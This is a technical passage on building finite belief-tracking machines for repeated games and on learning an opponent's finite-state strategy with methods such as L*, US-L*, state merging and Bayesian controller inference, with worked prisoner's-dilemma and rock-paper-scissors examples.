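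The machine is more accurate than the check requires. After any history that ends in A, the exact belief lies between 0.566 and 0.608, so the label 0.59 is never wrong by more than 0.024. The machine would therefore also meet the stricter bound λ = 0.05, but the edge check would reject it at that bound. The check would have to cover a belief of 0.385 in the state labelled 0.41, and an A would move this belief to 0.564, just outside the allowed range. No history leads to a belief of 0.385, since the exact belief never falls below 0.391. The algorithm does not use this fact, so it builds five states where three would be enough.

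### When the agent rarely switches

The machine grows as the agent's policy becomes more persistent. If the agent keeps its policy with probability 0.8 and λ is still 0.1, the algorithm needs 11 states when it processes them in the order it created them. If that probability is 0.95, the algorithm fails almost immediately.

The check fails at the first B after an A. After one A, the exact belief is now 0.77, and the check covers beliefs from 0.72 to 0.82. A B moves these to between 0.402 and 0.529, a range 0.127 wide. A single label can cover a width of only 0.1, so no label for the next state would pass. Reducing λ does not help, because even a tiny error grows by about a quarter at this point.

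After a longer run of As, a surprising action magnifies errors more. Suppose the exact belief is 0.93 and the machine's label is 0.92. If the next action is A, both values end up near 0.93 and the error shrinks to about a quarter. If it is B, the exact belief drops to 0.742 and the updated label is 0.718, so the error grows to 2.4 times its original size.

This is because Bayes' rule works with proportions. The two beliefs leave probabilities of 0.07 and 0.08 for the B-policy, which differ by only 0.01, but the second is a seventh larger than the first. While the agent keeps playing A, these small probabilities hardly affect the prediction. If the agent then plays B, the B-policy becomes plausible again, and the probability the player had left for it determines how far the belief falls.

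Surprises can magnify errors on average too. *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2019) gives an example with three hidden states in which two observers' beliefs start 0.3 apart. After both observers update on the same observation, the expected distance between their beliefs is 0.373. The possibility of a switch pulls beliefs back together, so whether errors grow or shrink depends on which effect is stronger.

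### When the algorithm is sure to succeed

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues give a condition under which the pull of switching always wins. Let t be the smallest entry in T. For a given observation, let α_max be the largest of the probabilities α₁ to αₙ, and let α_sum be their total. If

t > α_max / (α_sum + nα_max)

for every possible observation, the algorithm returns a finite machine for any λ above zero.

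The proof compares what the two steps of the update do to the distance between two beliefs.

**Every label gives each policy a probability of at least t.** The starting label gives each policy 1/n, and t is at most 1/n because the n entries in each row of T add up to 1. After any update, the belief in policy j is a weighted average of the entries Tᵢⱼ, none of which is below t.

Switching shrinks the distance between two beliefs to at most 1 − nt times its previous size. Each entry of T is the sum of t and a remainder. The t parts add t to the probability of every policy, whatever the belief was before, so they cancel when one belief is subtracted from the other. The remainders in each row add up to 1 − nt, so at most that share of the original difference remains.

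**Conditioning multiplies the distance by at most α_max / (tα_sum).** The printed proof has a gap here. Conditioning divides each belief by the probability it assigned to the observed action, but the proof treats the two probabilities as equal.

The bound itself is correct. Call the beliefs b and c, and call their divisors D_b and D_c, with b as the belief that has the larger divisor. For each policy,

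αᵢbᵢ / D_b − αᵢcᵢ / D_c ≤ αᵢ(bᵢ − cᵢ) / D_b,

because replacing D_c with the larger D_b can only reduce the amount subtracted. So wherever the conditioned b is above the conditioned c, the excess is at most α_max / D_b times the original excess of b over c. Both beliefs add up to 1, before and after conditioning, so the places where b is higher always account for exactly half of the distance. Doubling both sides gives the same bound for the whole distance, with a factor of α_max / D_b.

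It remains to show that D_b is at least tα_sum. This holds if at least one of the two beliefs gives every policy a probability of at least t. If that belief is b, the result is immediate. If it is c, the result follows because D_b is at least as large as D_c. The printed proof assumes that both beliefs meet this minimum, but the algorithm's edge check compares a label with every belief near it, including some that give a policy a probability below t, so the proof does not quite cover that check.

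Together, the two steps multiply the distance by at most L = (1 − nt)α_max / (tα_sum). Rearranging L < 1 gives the condition in the theorem. If L differs between observations, the rest of the proof uses the largest value.

The algorithm therefore never reports failure. If a belief is within λ of a label, the updated belief is within Lλ of the updated label. Since Lλ is less than λ, the check in step 3 always passes.

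The algorithm also terminates. Suppose an updated label is within (1 − L)λ of an existing one. Any belief the check covers ends up within Lλ of the updated label, so it is within Lλ + (1 − L)λ = λ of the existing one. The edge therefore passes the check, and the algorithm creates no new state. This keeps all labels more than (1 − L)λ apart, and only finitely many beliefs can be that far from each other.

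In the three-state example, α_max is 0.8, α_sum is 1 and n is 2, so t must exceed 0.8 / 2.6, or about 0.308. The example uses a t of 0.35, and L is 0.69. Any two labels must then differ by more than 0.0157 in their belief in the A-policy. These beliefs all lie between 0.35 and 0.65, so there can be at most 20 labels, and the algorithm needed only three.

The condition holds only if the agent switches policies often. Since α_sum can't exceed nα_max, t must be greater than 1/(2n), which is half of its maximum value. With four policies, the agent must change policy in more than 37.5% of rounds, and with many policies, in about half of them. Few people carrying out a plan would change their minds that often. The algorithm often succeeds even when the condition isn't met, as it did in the guessing game with a persistence of 0.8.

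### Finite machines that the algorithm misses

A good finite machine can exist even where the algorithm fails. McDonald and Yüksel review a theorem that guarantees exponential forgetting if every entry of T is positive, whatever actions the player observes. The theorem measures the gap between beliefs with the Hilbert metric, which uses ratios of probabilities.

With two policies, this metric is the difference in log odds between two beliefs, where a belief p has log odds log(p / (1 − p)). Conditioning on an action adds the same number to the log odds of every belief, so even a surprising action leaves the gap unchanged. If the agent keeps its policy with probability 0.95, the switching step then reduces the gap by at least a tenth.

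This makes it possible to build a machine by hand for the case in which the algorithm failed. The exact belief always stays between about 0.065 and 0.935, so its log odds stay between −2.66 and 2.66. The machine has 133 states whose log odds are 0.04 apart, centered on 0. After each observation, it applies the exact update to the current state's log odds and moves to the state nearest the result. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.02 per round, and at most nine tenths of the earlier error remains, so the total error never exceeds 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. This changes the belief by at most 0.05, which is what λ = 0.1 allows.

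Another option is to compute the belief from a window of recent actions alone. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) shows that, for a wider class of problems, the resulting error shrinks exponentially with the window's length, provided that the effect of the initial belief fades quickly enough. In the guessing game with a persistence of 0.95, the same log-odds calculation guarantees the required accuracy with the last 25 actions. But there are more than 33 million such windows, compared with the 133 states above. A machine built around beliefs needs fewer states because it can merge the many windows that lead to nearly the same belief.

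### Every history or typical histories

Tracking consistency limits the error after every history, including very unlikely ones. Kim (2026), in *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, calls this kind of requirement "overly restrictive" and instead limits the average error along the histories that a given policy of the player tends to produce. Kim proves that if the influence of the initial belief fades exponentially on average, the average error of a window also falls exponentially as the window gets longer.

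In the guessing game, suppose the exact belief is 0.93, the label 0.92 and the persistence 0.95, as before. The player expects an A with probability 0.758 and a B with probability 0.242. An A reduces the error from 0.01 to about 0.0025 and a B increases it to 0.024, so the expected error after the round is about 0.0077. Small errors shrink on average by at least a fifth at every belief the player can reach in this game. The edge check still fails because it must hold for the B each time.

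Average error is a reasonable standard when the agent ignores the player, since such an agent has no reason to steer the game towards histories on which the machine does badly. But the average depends on the assumed probabilities of those histories, so it will be larger than expected if the agent produces surprising sequences more often than the player's model predicts. Tracking consistency limits the error however often each sequence occurs, although the tracked belief still depends on the assumed policies and on T.

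Kim also points out that a window must generally include the player's own past actions, because they may have changed the hidden state. When the hidden state is an oblivious agent's policy, the window needs only those of these actions that are part of the visible game.

### Machine sizes in three games

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues tested the algorithm on three games:

- **Rock-paper-scissors**, with the four policies described above.
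- **Rock-paper-scissors with memory**, which has nine visible states, one for each pair of last moves. The agent has nine policies, such as mostly repeating its own last move or mostly playing what would have beaten the player's.
- **Anticipate and avoid**, in which both players move around a circular corridor of 25 rooms. The agent heads for one of four meeting rooms, and the player tries to keep away from it. The game has 625 visible states, one for each pair of positions.

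In each game, the agent switches policies with probability ε and is equally likely to switch to any of the others. The table gives the number of states in the machine and the time needed to build it.

| Game | Switching probability ε | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.5 | 6 states, 0.34 s | 10 states, 0.4 s |
| | 0.4 | 20 states, 0.92 s | 29 states, 1.1 s |
| | 0.3 | 80 states, 4.6 s | 115 states, 4.9 s |
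| | 0.2 | failed after 0.02 s | failed after 0.4 s |
| With memory | 0.6 | 77 states, 28.7 s | 176 states, 55 s |
| | 0.55 | 228 states, 117 s | 448 states, 215 s |
| | 0.5 | 834 states, 743 s | 1,516 states, 1,101 s |
| | 0.45 | failed after 14.2 s | no result after 1 hour |
| Anticipate and avoid | 0.55 | 7 states, 1.5 s | 17 states, 2.6 s |
| | 0.5 | 12 states, 4.3 s | 28 states, 6.9 s |
| | 0.45 | 26 states, 8.8 s | 61 states, 14.5 s |
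| | 0.4 | 66 states, 19.7 s | 137 states, 34.6 s |
| | 0.35 | 194 states, 68.5 s | 366 states, 77.6 s |
| | 0.3 | failed after 4 s | 1,289 states, 305.4 s |

Four of these entries correct an obvious error in the original table. For anticipate and avoid with λ = 0.1, that table swaps the sizes and times between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.35, so it lists a machine with 4.3 states.

The meaning of ε also needs correcting. The original paper describes it as the probability that the agent *keeps* its policy, but uses ε/(n − 1) for the probability of each switch, so the probabilities don't add up to 1. In the later conference version, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues change the probability of each switch to (1 − ε)/(n − 1), but still give ε/(n − 1) as the smallest entry in T, which is right only if ε is the probability of switching. That version omits the longer proofs, so it doesn't fix the gap in the termination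 proof either.

The rock-paper-scissors results show that ε is not the probability of keeping a policy. If it were, the smallest entry in T at ε = 0.2 would be 0.2. The theorem guarantees success in this game when the smallest entry is above 0.15, yet the algorithm failed at ε = 0.2.

If ε is the probability of switching, the failure at ε = 0.2 can be reproduced by hand. The starting label gives equal belief to the four policies. Moving 0.05 from the policy that avoids scissors to the policy that avoids paper gives a new belief at a distance of 0.1 from that label. Both policies play rock half of the time, so rock still has a probability of 1/3, and conditioning on it multiplies the distance by 0.5 / (1/3) = 1.5. A switch to each of the other policies has probability 0.2 / 3, so the switching step multiplies the distance by 1 − 4 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.73. The result is 0.11, which is above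 λ, so the first edge fails. At ε = 0.3 the same calculation gives 0.09, and the edge passes.

On this reading, the algorithm succeeded well outside the conditions the theorem requires. In plain rock-paper-scissors, only the runs with ε = 0.5 meet the condition, with a smallest entry of 0.167. The runs at 0.4 and 0.3 succeeded without meeting it, with smallest entries of 0.133 and 0.1. In the version with memory, the condition requires a smallest entry above about 0.081, and even ε = 0.6 gives only 0.075, so the theorem covers none of the successful runs.

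The switching probability affects the size of the machine more than the required accuracy does. Halving λ makes the machines 1.4 to 2.4 times as large. In plain rock-paper-scissors, lowering ε by 0.1 makes them roughly three to four times as large. The number of policies also affects the size. At ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the game with nine policies needs 834 states, while the two games with four policies need 6 and 12.

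The algorithm can sometimes succeed with a stricter bound λ after failing with a looser one. In anticipate and avoid with ε = 0.3, it failed at λ = 0.1 but built a machine at λ = 0.05. With a smaller λ, each check covers only beliefs close to the label, so it may leave out the more distant ones for which a surprising action causes the most trouble. This can't help where errors grow even right next to the label, as in plain rock-paper-scissors at ε = 0.2.

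Since failures usually show up within seconds, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues suggest raising ε until the algorithm succeeds. However, the resulting machine's labels stay close to the belief of a player who thinks the agent switches policies more often than it does. Such a player discounts old evidence too quickly, so after a long run of consistent actions, they will be less sure of the agent's policy than the evidence warrants.

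## Learning the machine from observed behaviour

An information state machine requires a list of the policies the other agent might follow. A player without such a list has to work out the agent's machine from its behaviour. Some players can restart the agent and try any sequence of moves on it. Others can observe the agent only during play, or have only a recording or a noisy view of its moves.

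### Learning by asking questions

The easiest agent to learn is a deterministic machine that reads the player's moves and answers each with a move of its own. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, learns such a machine by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner gives a sequence of the player's moves and asks what the agent would play next after that sequence, starting from its initial state. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole machine. If the proposed machine is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, a sequence of moves after which the machine and the agent play differently. Oliveira (2010), in *Limitations of Learning in Automata-Based Systems*, adapts the method to games.

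The learner records the agent's responses in an observation table. Each row stands for a history of the player's moves, and each column for a test, which is a further sequence of moves. Each cell holds the agent's next move after the history followed by the test. If two histories have different rows, the agent must have been in different states after them. A machine needs one state for each distinct way its play can continue, and a row is a finite sample of one such continuation.

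The upper rows of the table represent the states found so far. The lower rows extend each upper history by one move. Before it proposes a machine, the learner checks two properties:

- The table is closed if every lower row matches some upper row. If one does not, it reveals a new state, and the learner moves it to the upper part.
- The table is consistent if any two upper histories with the same row still have matching rows after each further move. If they do not, the learner adds a test that separates them.

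This use of "consistent" concerns only the table, and differs from the four requirements listed earlier.

Against tit-for-tat, the learner starts with the empty history and no further moves as its only test. The agent opens with C (cooperate). It plays C after the player's C and D (defect) after the player's D. The row for D matches no upper row, so the learner moves it up and asks about DC and DD:

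| Player's moves so far | Agent's next move | State |
|---|---|---|
| none | C | 1 |
| D | D | 2 |
| C | C | 1 |
| DC | C | 1 |
| DD | D | 2 |

The table is now closed and consistent. Its rows for D, C, DC and DD show that, from either state, C leads to state 1 and D to state 2. The learner has found tit-for-tat with five membership queries, and the equivalence query confirms it.

Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, takes longer. The agent plays C at the start, after C and after D, so the first table has only one state, and the learner proposes a machine that always cooperates. The teacher returns the counterexample DD. The learner adds D and DD to the upper rows and finds that the table is inconsistent: the empty history and D have the same row, but one more D leads to cooperation in the first case and defection in the second. It therefore adds D as a test:

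| Player's moves so far | Agent's next move | Agent's next move after one more D | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | C | C | 1 |
| D | C | D | 2 |
| DD | D | D | 3 |
| C | C | C | 1 |
| DC | C | C | 1 |
| DDC | C | C | 1 |
| DDD | D | D | 3 |

This table gives the correct three-state machine after eleven different membership queries and two equivalence queries. In general, each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so for an agent with n states, the learner proposes at most n − 1 wrong machines. The number of membership queries grows polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample.

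### Learning during play

An opponent in a real game does not answer questions, and the player usually can't restart it. *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) adapts L* to this situation. Its algorithm, US-L* ("unsupervised L*"), fills some cells of the table from the moves played so far and the others with predictions. When the opponent makes a move that the current model did not predict, the algorithm treats that move as a counterexample and revises the table.

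The forecasts can be wrong, so the learned machine can also be wrong. It may lack a transition for some moves, because US-L*, unlike L*, does not always produce a closed table. Oliveira shows that in that case a player can't compute a best response, since it doesn't know what would follow those moves. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2016), in *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents’ Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs*, add that the method does not bound the complexity of the machine it learns.

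To separate the effect of wrong forecasts from the effect of having no teacher, Oliveira studies a variant called L+. It gets a correct answer for every cell but receives a counterexample only if it happens to meet one in play. Even this learner can fail in the prisoner's dilemma. In Oliveira's example, the opponent cooperates until the player defects, then defects until the player has cooperated twice. The player sees cooperation after C and CC, concludes that the opponent always cooperates, and tries a defection. The revised table contains these answers:

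| Player's moves so far | Opponent's next move |
|---|---|
| none, C or CC | C |
| D or CD | D |
| CDC or CDD | D |

The table is closed and consistent, so L+ stops. It has learned the grim trigger machine, which never forgives a defection. One more query, about CDCC, would have shown that the opponent forgives a defection after two cooperative moves.

This mistake can greatly reduce a player's payoff. With the payoffs used earlier and each round counting 0.9 times as much as the one before, a player who believes it faces grim trigger will keep defecting and get a total of 10. Cooperating twice and then returning to mutual cooperation would give it 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 24.3.

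Oliveira proves that L+ finds the right machine if its tests cover enough future moves. One extra move is enough here. But if R moves are necessary, even two possible actions give 2ᴿ tests, or 1,024 for ten moves.

More agents also make learning harder, because the learner must model their combined machine. Oliveira ran L+ on thousands of randomly generated markets in which the other firms each chose a product segment. The worst computing times grew roughly as the cube of the number of states when there were three other firms, and as the fifth power when there were five. Oliveira concludes that computing time grows exponentially with the number of agents.

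### Trying moves to learn more

A player who always plays the best response to its current model may never reach the situations where that model is wrong. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, therefore add a strategy for exploring the opponent's behaviour. In their experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model-based learner did better than non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners, which improve their choices by trial and error. Exploration improved the model-based learner's results significantly.

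Exploration can also do permanent harm. Suppose a player has seen only mutual cooperation and thinks the opponent either always cooperates or plays grim trigger. Cooperating forever earns 30 with the discounting above. Defecting earns 50 if the opponent always cooperates, since the player can keep defecting, but only 14 if the opponent plays grim trigger. The player should defect only if the probability that the opponent always cooperates is above 44%.

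Carmel and Markovitch (1998) give the player a probability distribution over several models of the opponent, all consistent with past play. The player values each move for its long-run reward and for what it may reveal about the opponent. This approach did better than other exploration methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its success depends on which models are included, because a player who leaves out grim trigger will see no danger in defecting.

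### Many machines fit the same data

Sample consistency, the requirement that a learned machine reproduce all the observed data, is easy to achieve. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, the machines that fit the data include one that always cooperates, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, and a 101-state machine that will defect in the next round. Oliveira proves that there is always a larger machine that fits the same data, so sample consistency alone cannot identify the agent.

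Learners usually prefer the smallest machine consistent with the data, because a machine with few states has less room to memorise the data. This preference is only a rule of thumb. In the example, following it means guessing that the opponent cooperates unconditionally, which is the most dangerous guess if the opponent is playing grim trigger.

Finding the smallest machine is also NP-hard when the learner can't choose its data. The learner must decide which moments in the recording belong to the same state. Even ten moments can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and putting two together may force many others together later. It is NP-hard even to guarantee a machine whose size is within a fixed polynomial of the smallest. L* avoids the problem by querying for exactly the data that tell two states apart.

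### Combination locks and simple machines

A learner that chooses its own moves may still learn slowly. *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) describes an opponent for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that works like a combination lock. Half of its Q states form a cycle that gives both players an agreed average payoff. A wrong move by the learner leads to the other half, a chain of states in which the opponent always defects. The learner can leave the chain only by playing a secret sequence of cooperative moves and defections.

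A player who doesn't know the cycle is almost certain to end up in the chain. At each new state of the cycle, a guess is wrong half the time, so in a machine with 20 states, ten of them in the cycle, the chance of getting through the whole cycle is 1 in 1,024. In the chain, the player can't tell from the opponent's moves how much of the code they have entered correctly. If each wrong move sends the player back to the start of the chain, random play takes 2,046 rounds on average to enter a code of ten moves and about two million to enter one of twenty.

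Mor and colleagues give a lower bound on the order of 2^Q for the learning time. Only half of the Q states are in the chain, so the exponent should be Q/2, but the growth is still exponential. L* would need only polynomial time here because the teacher's counterexample would contain the code.

Mor and colleagues then look for opponents that a player can learn quickly. They start from the payoffs an opponent wants to achieve. A machine "supports" a pair of average payoffs if one of its cycles produces them and every cycle that pays the opponent less also pays the player less. The second condition prevents the player from gaining at the opponent's expense. A machine is simple if it is the least complex one that supports its payoffs. Complexity depends first on the number of states and then on the number of blocks of similar states, which are states where the player's best move earns the same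 payoff.

Tit-for-tat is simple in that it has only two states, the fewest that can support mutual cooperation. One state is not enough, because a player could exploit an opponent that always cooperates.

The proof that players can learn simple machines quickly counts how many there are:

1. A simple machine consists of one cycle and one punishment chain. If it had several chains, redirecting every wrong move to the harshest would make the others unnecessary.
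2. In the chain, the opponent defects and the player must cooperate to get out. This is the harshest punishment per round, so it needs the fewest states.
3. The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs, and a simple machine has at most one block of states for each. If it had two blocks with the same payoff, joining them would make it simpler.
4. The blocks can come in at most 4! = 24 orders. Their lengths can combine in fewer than Q³ ways, because the last length follows from the others. There are therefore fewer than 24Q³ simple machines with Q states.

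For 20 states, this means fewer than 192,000 candidates, compared with about 10⁵⁸ ways to fill in the table of a 20-state machine with two inputs and two outputs. The player can test the candidates in polynomial time because it can always escape punishment by cooperating for long enough. The theorem's stated time bound is linear in Q, but the counting argument supports only a polynomial bound.

The result holds only if the player knows in advance that the opponent is simple. It also does not cover unforgiving opponents such as grim trigger, because Mor and colleagues consider only machines that can get from any state to any other.

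### Merging states in a recording

If the player has only a recording, it can no longer choose moves that tell two states apart. The standard method starts with a machine that has a separate state for every moment in the recording, then merges states as long as the result still fits the data. Here is a short recording of tit-for-tat:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
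| Agent's move | C | C | D | D | C | C | D |
| Other player's move | C | D | D | C | C | D | |

The learner first merges rounds 1 and 2 into one state because the agent cooperates in both. Round 3 needs a second state because the agent defects, and round 4 can share that state.

Round 5 is more informative because putting it in the first state also determines the states of rounds 6 and 7, through the transitions already found. The other player's C in round 5 keeps the machine in the first state for round 6, and their D in round 6 moves it to the second state for round 7. The agent's moves in both rounds match these states. All seven rounds now fit into two states, and the machine is tit-for-tat.

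If the agent had cooperated in round 7, this merge would have put a cooperation and a defection into the same state. The learner would then have had to undo the merge and give round 5 its own state.

A wrong merge may not cause an immediate contradiction, and it then distorts every later step. Many methods therefore make the best-supported merges first. In the example, the merge of round 5 has more support than the merge of rounds 1 and 2 because it also correctly predicts two later moves. If the recording covers every transition and rules out every wrong merge, the method recovers the agent's machine. Otherwise, it guarantees only a machine that is consistent with the recording.

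Exact methods search until they find the smallest machine that fits the observed behaviour. According to Oliveira and Silva, Biermann proposed the basic search in 1972 and, in 1975, a version that is much faster on most hard problems. Their own work applies more advanced search techniques, though the problem remains NP-hard in the worst case.

State merging needs more data if the agent randomises, because a different move no longer proves that the state is different. The learner has to compare how often the agent plays each move in each state. If the observed frequencies of a move are 0.8 in one state and 0.6 in another, a common test based on Hoeffding's bound on sampling error needs about 185 visits to each state to separate them at the 5% level. With 20 visits to each, a learner using this test would merge states whose observed frequencies differ by as much as 0.6.

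### Assuming only a limit on memory

Another option is to stop looking for the agent's states and assume only that it acts on at most the last K rounds. Zhu and Lin's result then applies, and the recent windows of play are the states of an ordinary decision problem. The player has to learn how likely the agent is to take each action after each window.

If the player knows only an upper limit on K, it can test shorter memories first. For each length k, it checks whether the agent's action frequencies after the last k rounds change when the player also considers the round before those. If they do, k is too short. The player can use k if none of the longer windows up to the limit changes the frequencies by more than sampling error.

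The amount of data depends on the number of windows. Suppose the player wants every estimated probability to be within 0.1 of the true one, with at most a 5% chance of any failure. In a game with two players and two actions each, Hoeffding's bound gives:

| Memory K | Windows | Visits needed per window | Total rounds, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 324 | 5,184 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 532 | 544,768 |

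A player needs less data than this if it can ignore windows that no good strategy would visit. It also has to plan moves that reach the windows it knows too little about.

If the opponent's memory is within the known limit, a player using an algorithm of this kind is guaranteed, with high probability, to earn close to the best-response payoff after a manageable number of rounds. Against other opponents, the player can fall back on the strategy that maximises its worst-case payoff, so it doesn't lose much by having assumed a short memory.

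A player can make an irreversible mistake while learning how an opponent behaves. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates exactly when both players cooperated in the last round, so it needs only one round of memory if the window includes both players' moves. But after one exploratory defection, the player can never return to mutual cooperation. The guarantee therefore has to exclude such opponents or compare the player only with the best result still available.

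### Learning from noisy observations

In many games with imperfect information, the player never sees the other agent's moves directly. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz address this case with a Bayesian method that estimates how probable different machines are, rather than choosing one that reproduces the data.

The agent's controller chooses actions at random in each node, but its transitions are deterministic and depend on the action taken and the agent's next observation. The player knows the rules of the world and how reliable the agent's observations are, but not the number of nodes, the transitions or the action probabilities. It also doesn't see what the agent observes.

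#### A prior that leaves the size open

The player needs a prior probability for every possible controller, including very large ones. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz use a stick-breaking prior, which divides a stick of length 1 into infinitely many pieces, one for each possible node. The first piece is a random part of the stick, and its length is the probability that any given transition leads to node 1. The second piece is a random part of what remains and gives the probability for node 2, and so on. The parameter α sets the average share broken off each time to 1/(1 + α). A larger α leaves more of the stick for later nodes and so favours larger controllers.

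The same prior has a simpler form if the player assigns the transitions one at a time. A transition leads to an existing node with probability proportional to the number of transitions that already lead there, and to a new node with probability proportional to α. For example, suppose α is 1, three transitions lead to node 1, and two lead to node 2. The next transition leads to node 1 with probability 3/6, to node 2 with probability 2/6, and to a new node with probability 1/6.

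With three actions and two observations, each node has six outgoing transitions. The prior probability that the controller has just one node is then 1/7 for α = 1 and about 0.002 for α = 5. The method learns α from the data along with the controller.

A second prior covers the action probabilities. With two actions and its parameter λ set to 2, it treats every probability of playing A as equally likely beforehand. If a node has produced a As and b Bs, the average probability of that exact sequence over all possible values is

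a! b! / (a + b + 1)!.

This formula makes the method add a node only when the data justify it. Suppose an agent alternates between A and B for eight rounds. In a one-node controller, the same node produces all four As and four Bs, and the formula gives 0.0016. In a controller that alternates between two nodes, one node produces the As and the other produces the Bs. The formula then gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the second controller fits the data about 25 times as well.

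If each of the two nodes had instead produced two As and two Bs, the second controller would give 0.0011, less than the first controller gives. The extra node would make the explanation worse, even before we account for the prior on transitions.

#### Searching through controllers

There are too many controllers to compute all their probabilities, so the method draws a sample using Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with one controller and repeatedly makes random changes, chosen so that in the long run it visits each controller in proportion to its probability given the data. It uses four kinds of change:

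1. **Redirect one transition.** The method picks a transition at random and weighs each possible destination by its prior probability and by how well the resulting controller explains the agent's actions. A new node would need transitions of its own, so the method tries 50 randomly generated versions of it.
2. **Split or merge nodes.** Every 50 rounds of sampling, the method picks two transitions. If they lead to the same node, it proposes to split that node. If they lead to different nodes, it proposes to merge them. Single redirections might take a very long time to reach the same result, because the controllers in between may explain the data badly.
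3. **Resample what the player did not see.** The method draws a new sequence of world states, agent actions and agent observations that could have produced the player's own observations.
4. **Resample α and λ.** This lets the data influence how many nodes to expect and how random the actions in each node are.

The third change lets the method learn from noisy data. Suppose the current controller gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent went left, but a sensor that is correct 80% of the time reports that it went right. The weights are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for left and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for right, so the method samples left with probability 0.69. Later observations also affect this probability, because moving left and moving right put the agent in different places. The method first works backwards through the data to compute how probable the later data are given each possible situation, then samples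 the hidden sequence forwards.

Learning the machine from observed behaviour requires a good model of the world and of both agents' sensors. Without one, Panella and Gmytrasiewicz recommend treating the other agent's actions as part of the environment's randomness and using reinforcement learning.

#### Test problems and results

Panella and Gmytrasiewicz tested the method on three problems:

- **The tiger problem.** A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent can listen for growls, which sometimes seem to come from the wrong side, or open a door. Its controller has 5 nodes.
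- **A maze of 3 × 4 squares.** The agent tries to reach one corner while the player tries to catch it. The player's observations reveal the agent's position with an accuracy of 0.8. The agent's controller has 42 nodes.
- **Aerial reconnaissance on a 5 × 5 grid.** The agent heads for a safe house, and the player, controlling an unmanned aircraft, tries to intercept it. The player observes the agent's position with an accuracy of 0.9. The agent's controller has 36 nodes.

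The first experiment measured prediction error when the player could see all the agent's actions and observations. The researchers ran the sampler for 5,000 iterations in each of ten trials and kept 25 controllers per trial. They then compared the action probabilities of the learned and true controllers using the Kullback–Leibler distance, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. They gave more weight to pairs of nodes that the two controllers often occupied at the same time.

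In the tiger problem, the error was close to zero with 64 or more observations, and the learned controllers settled at the correct 5 nodes. The other two problems needed much longer sequences, up to about a million observations, and their errors fell gradually towards zero. In the reconnaissance problem the number of nodes approached 36, while in the maze it stayed below 42 even when the predictions were almost perfect. The agent spent less than 1% of its time in more than half of the maze controller's nodes, so the data contained little information about them.

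The second experiment used the player's noisy observations and measured its reward. The player added the 25 sampled controllers to the hidden state of its own planning problem and used a Monte Carlo planner, which chooses actions by simulating possible futures. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz ran 20 trials for each problem and amount of data, with 1,000 simulated games per trial. They compared the learned models with two simple ones. One gave all actions equal probability, and the other gave each action a probability equal to its long-run frequency. They also included a player that knew the true controller.

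| Problem | Observations used for learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 16 to 1,024 | above both simple models, approaching that of the true controller |
| Maze | 256 to 16,384 | about 90% of the gain from knowing the true controller after 256 observations |
| Reconnaissance | 256 to 16,384 | above both simple models, approaching that of the true controller |

The 90% figure for the maze is the improvement over predicting that all actions are equally likely. The learned controllers were usually smaller than in the first experiment, since noise hides some of the patterns in the agent's behaviour. A player can therefore gain most of the available reward with a model that is far from complete.

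An earlier paper, Panella and Gmytrasiewicz's *Nonparametric Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Policies in Interactive POMDPs* (2015), shows how the agent's complexity affects the data needed. In its tiger problem experiment, the agent hears growls correctly with probability 0.96, 0.85 or 0.7. Its best controllers have 3, 5 and 7 nodes respectively, because an agent with poorer hearing has to listen more often before it opens a door. Over 40 trials for each amount of data, the player's reward rose with more observations in all three cases, but the player needed the most data to do well against the 7-node controller.

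All these tests used agents with a fixed controller that did not react to the player's actual behaviour, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an agent that was also learning about the player. The method describes only what the agent does, unlike models that ascribe beliefs and goals to it.

### Neural networks and programs as opponents

If the other agent is a neural network and the player has a copy of it, the player can restart the copy and test any sequence of moves. L* then works almost unchanged, except for the equivalence query, which would require comparing a machine with the network on infinitely many sequences. The player can compare them on random sequences instead. If the machine is wrong on more than 1% of sequences drawn this way, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests is below 5%.

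The guarantee covers only the kind of sequence the player tests. If the network contained a combination lock with a 20-move code, random tests would almost certainly miss it.

The player can also examine the recurrent network's memory, a list of numbers that changes with each input. The player can group similar lists, treat each group as a state, and record which state each input leads to from each state. If the same input takes lists in the same group to different groups, the player has to split that group.

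Some agents are easier to describe with a program than with a finite machine. For example, an agent might play A whenever the player has played A more often than B. A finite machine would need a state for every possible difference between the two counts, but a program needs only a counter and a comparison. A language model can generate such programs from a recording of past play, and the player can discard those that fail to reproduce it. The remaining programs are all consistent with the recording, but they may still predict different next moves.

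### Comparing the methods

The methods differ mainly in how much access they require. They can guarantee finding the exact machine only with a teacher, a strong assumption about the agent, or unusually complete data.

| Method | What the player can do and see | Data needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* | restart the agent, choose all moves and receive counterexamples | polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample | the exact machine |
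| US-L*, by Carmel and Markovitch | see all moves during play | no known limit | none that the machine is correct |
| Testing simple machines, by Mor and colleagues | see all moves during play | polynomial in the number of states | the correct machine, if the agent is simple |
| State merging | see all moves in a recording | enough to show every transition and rule out every wrong merge | the correct machine with such data, otherwise sample consistency |
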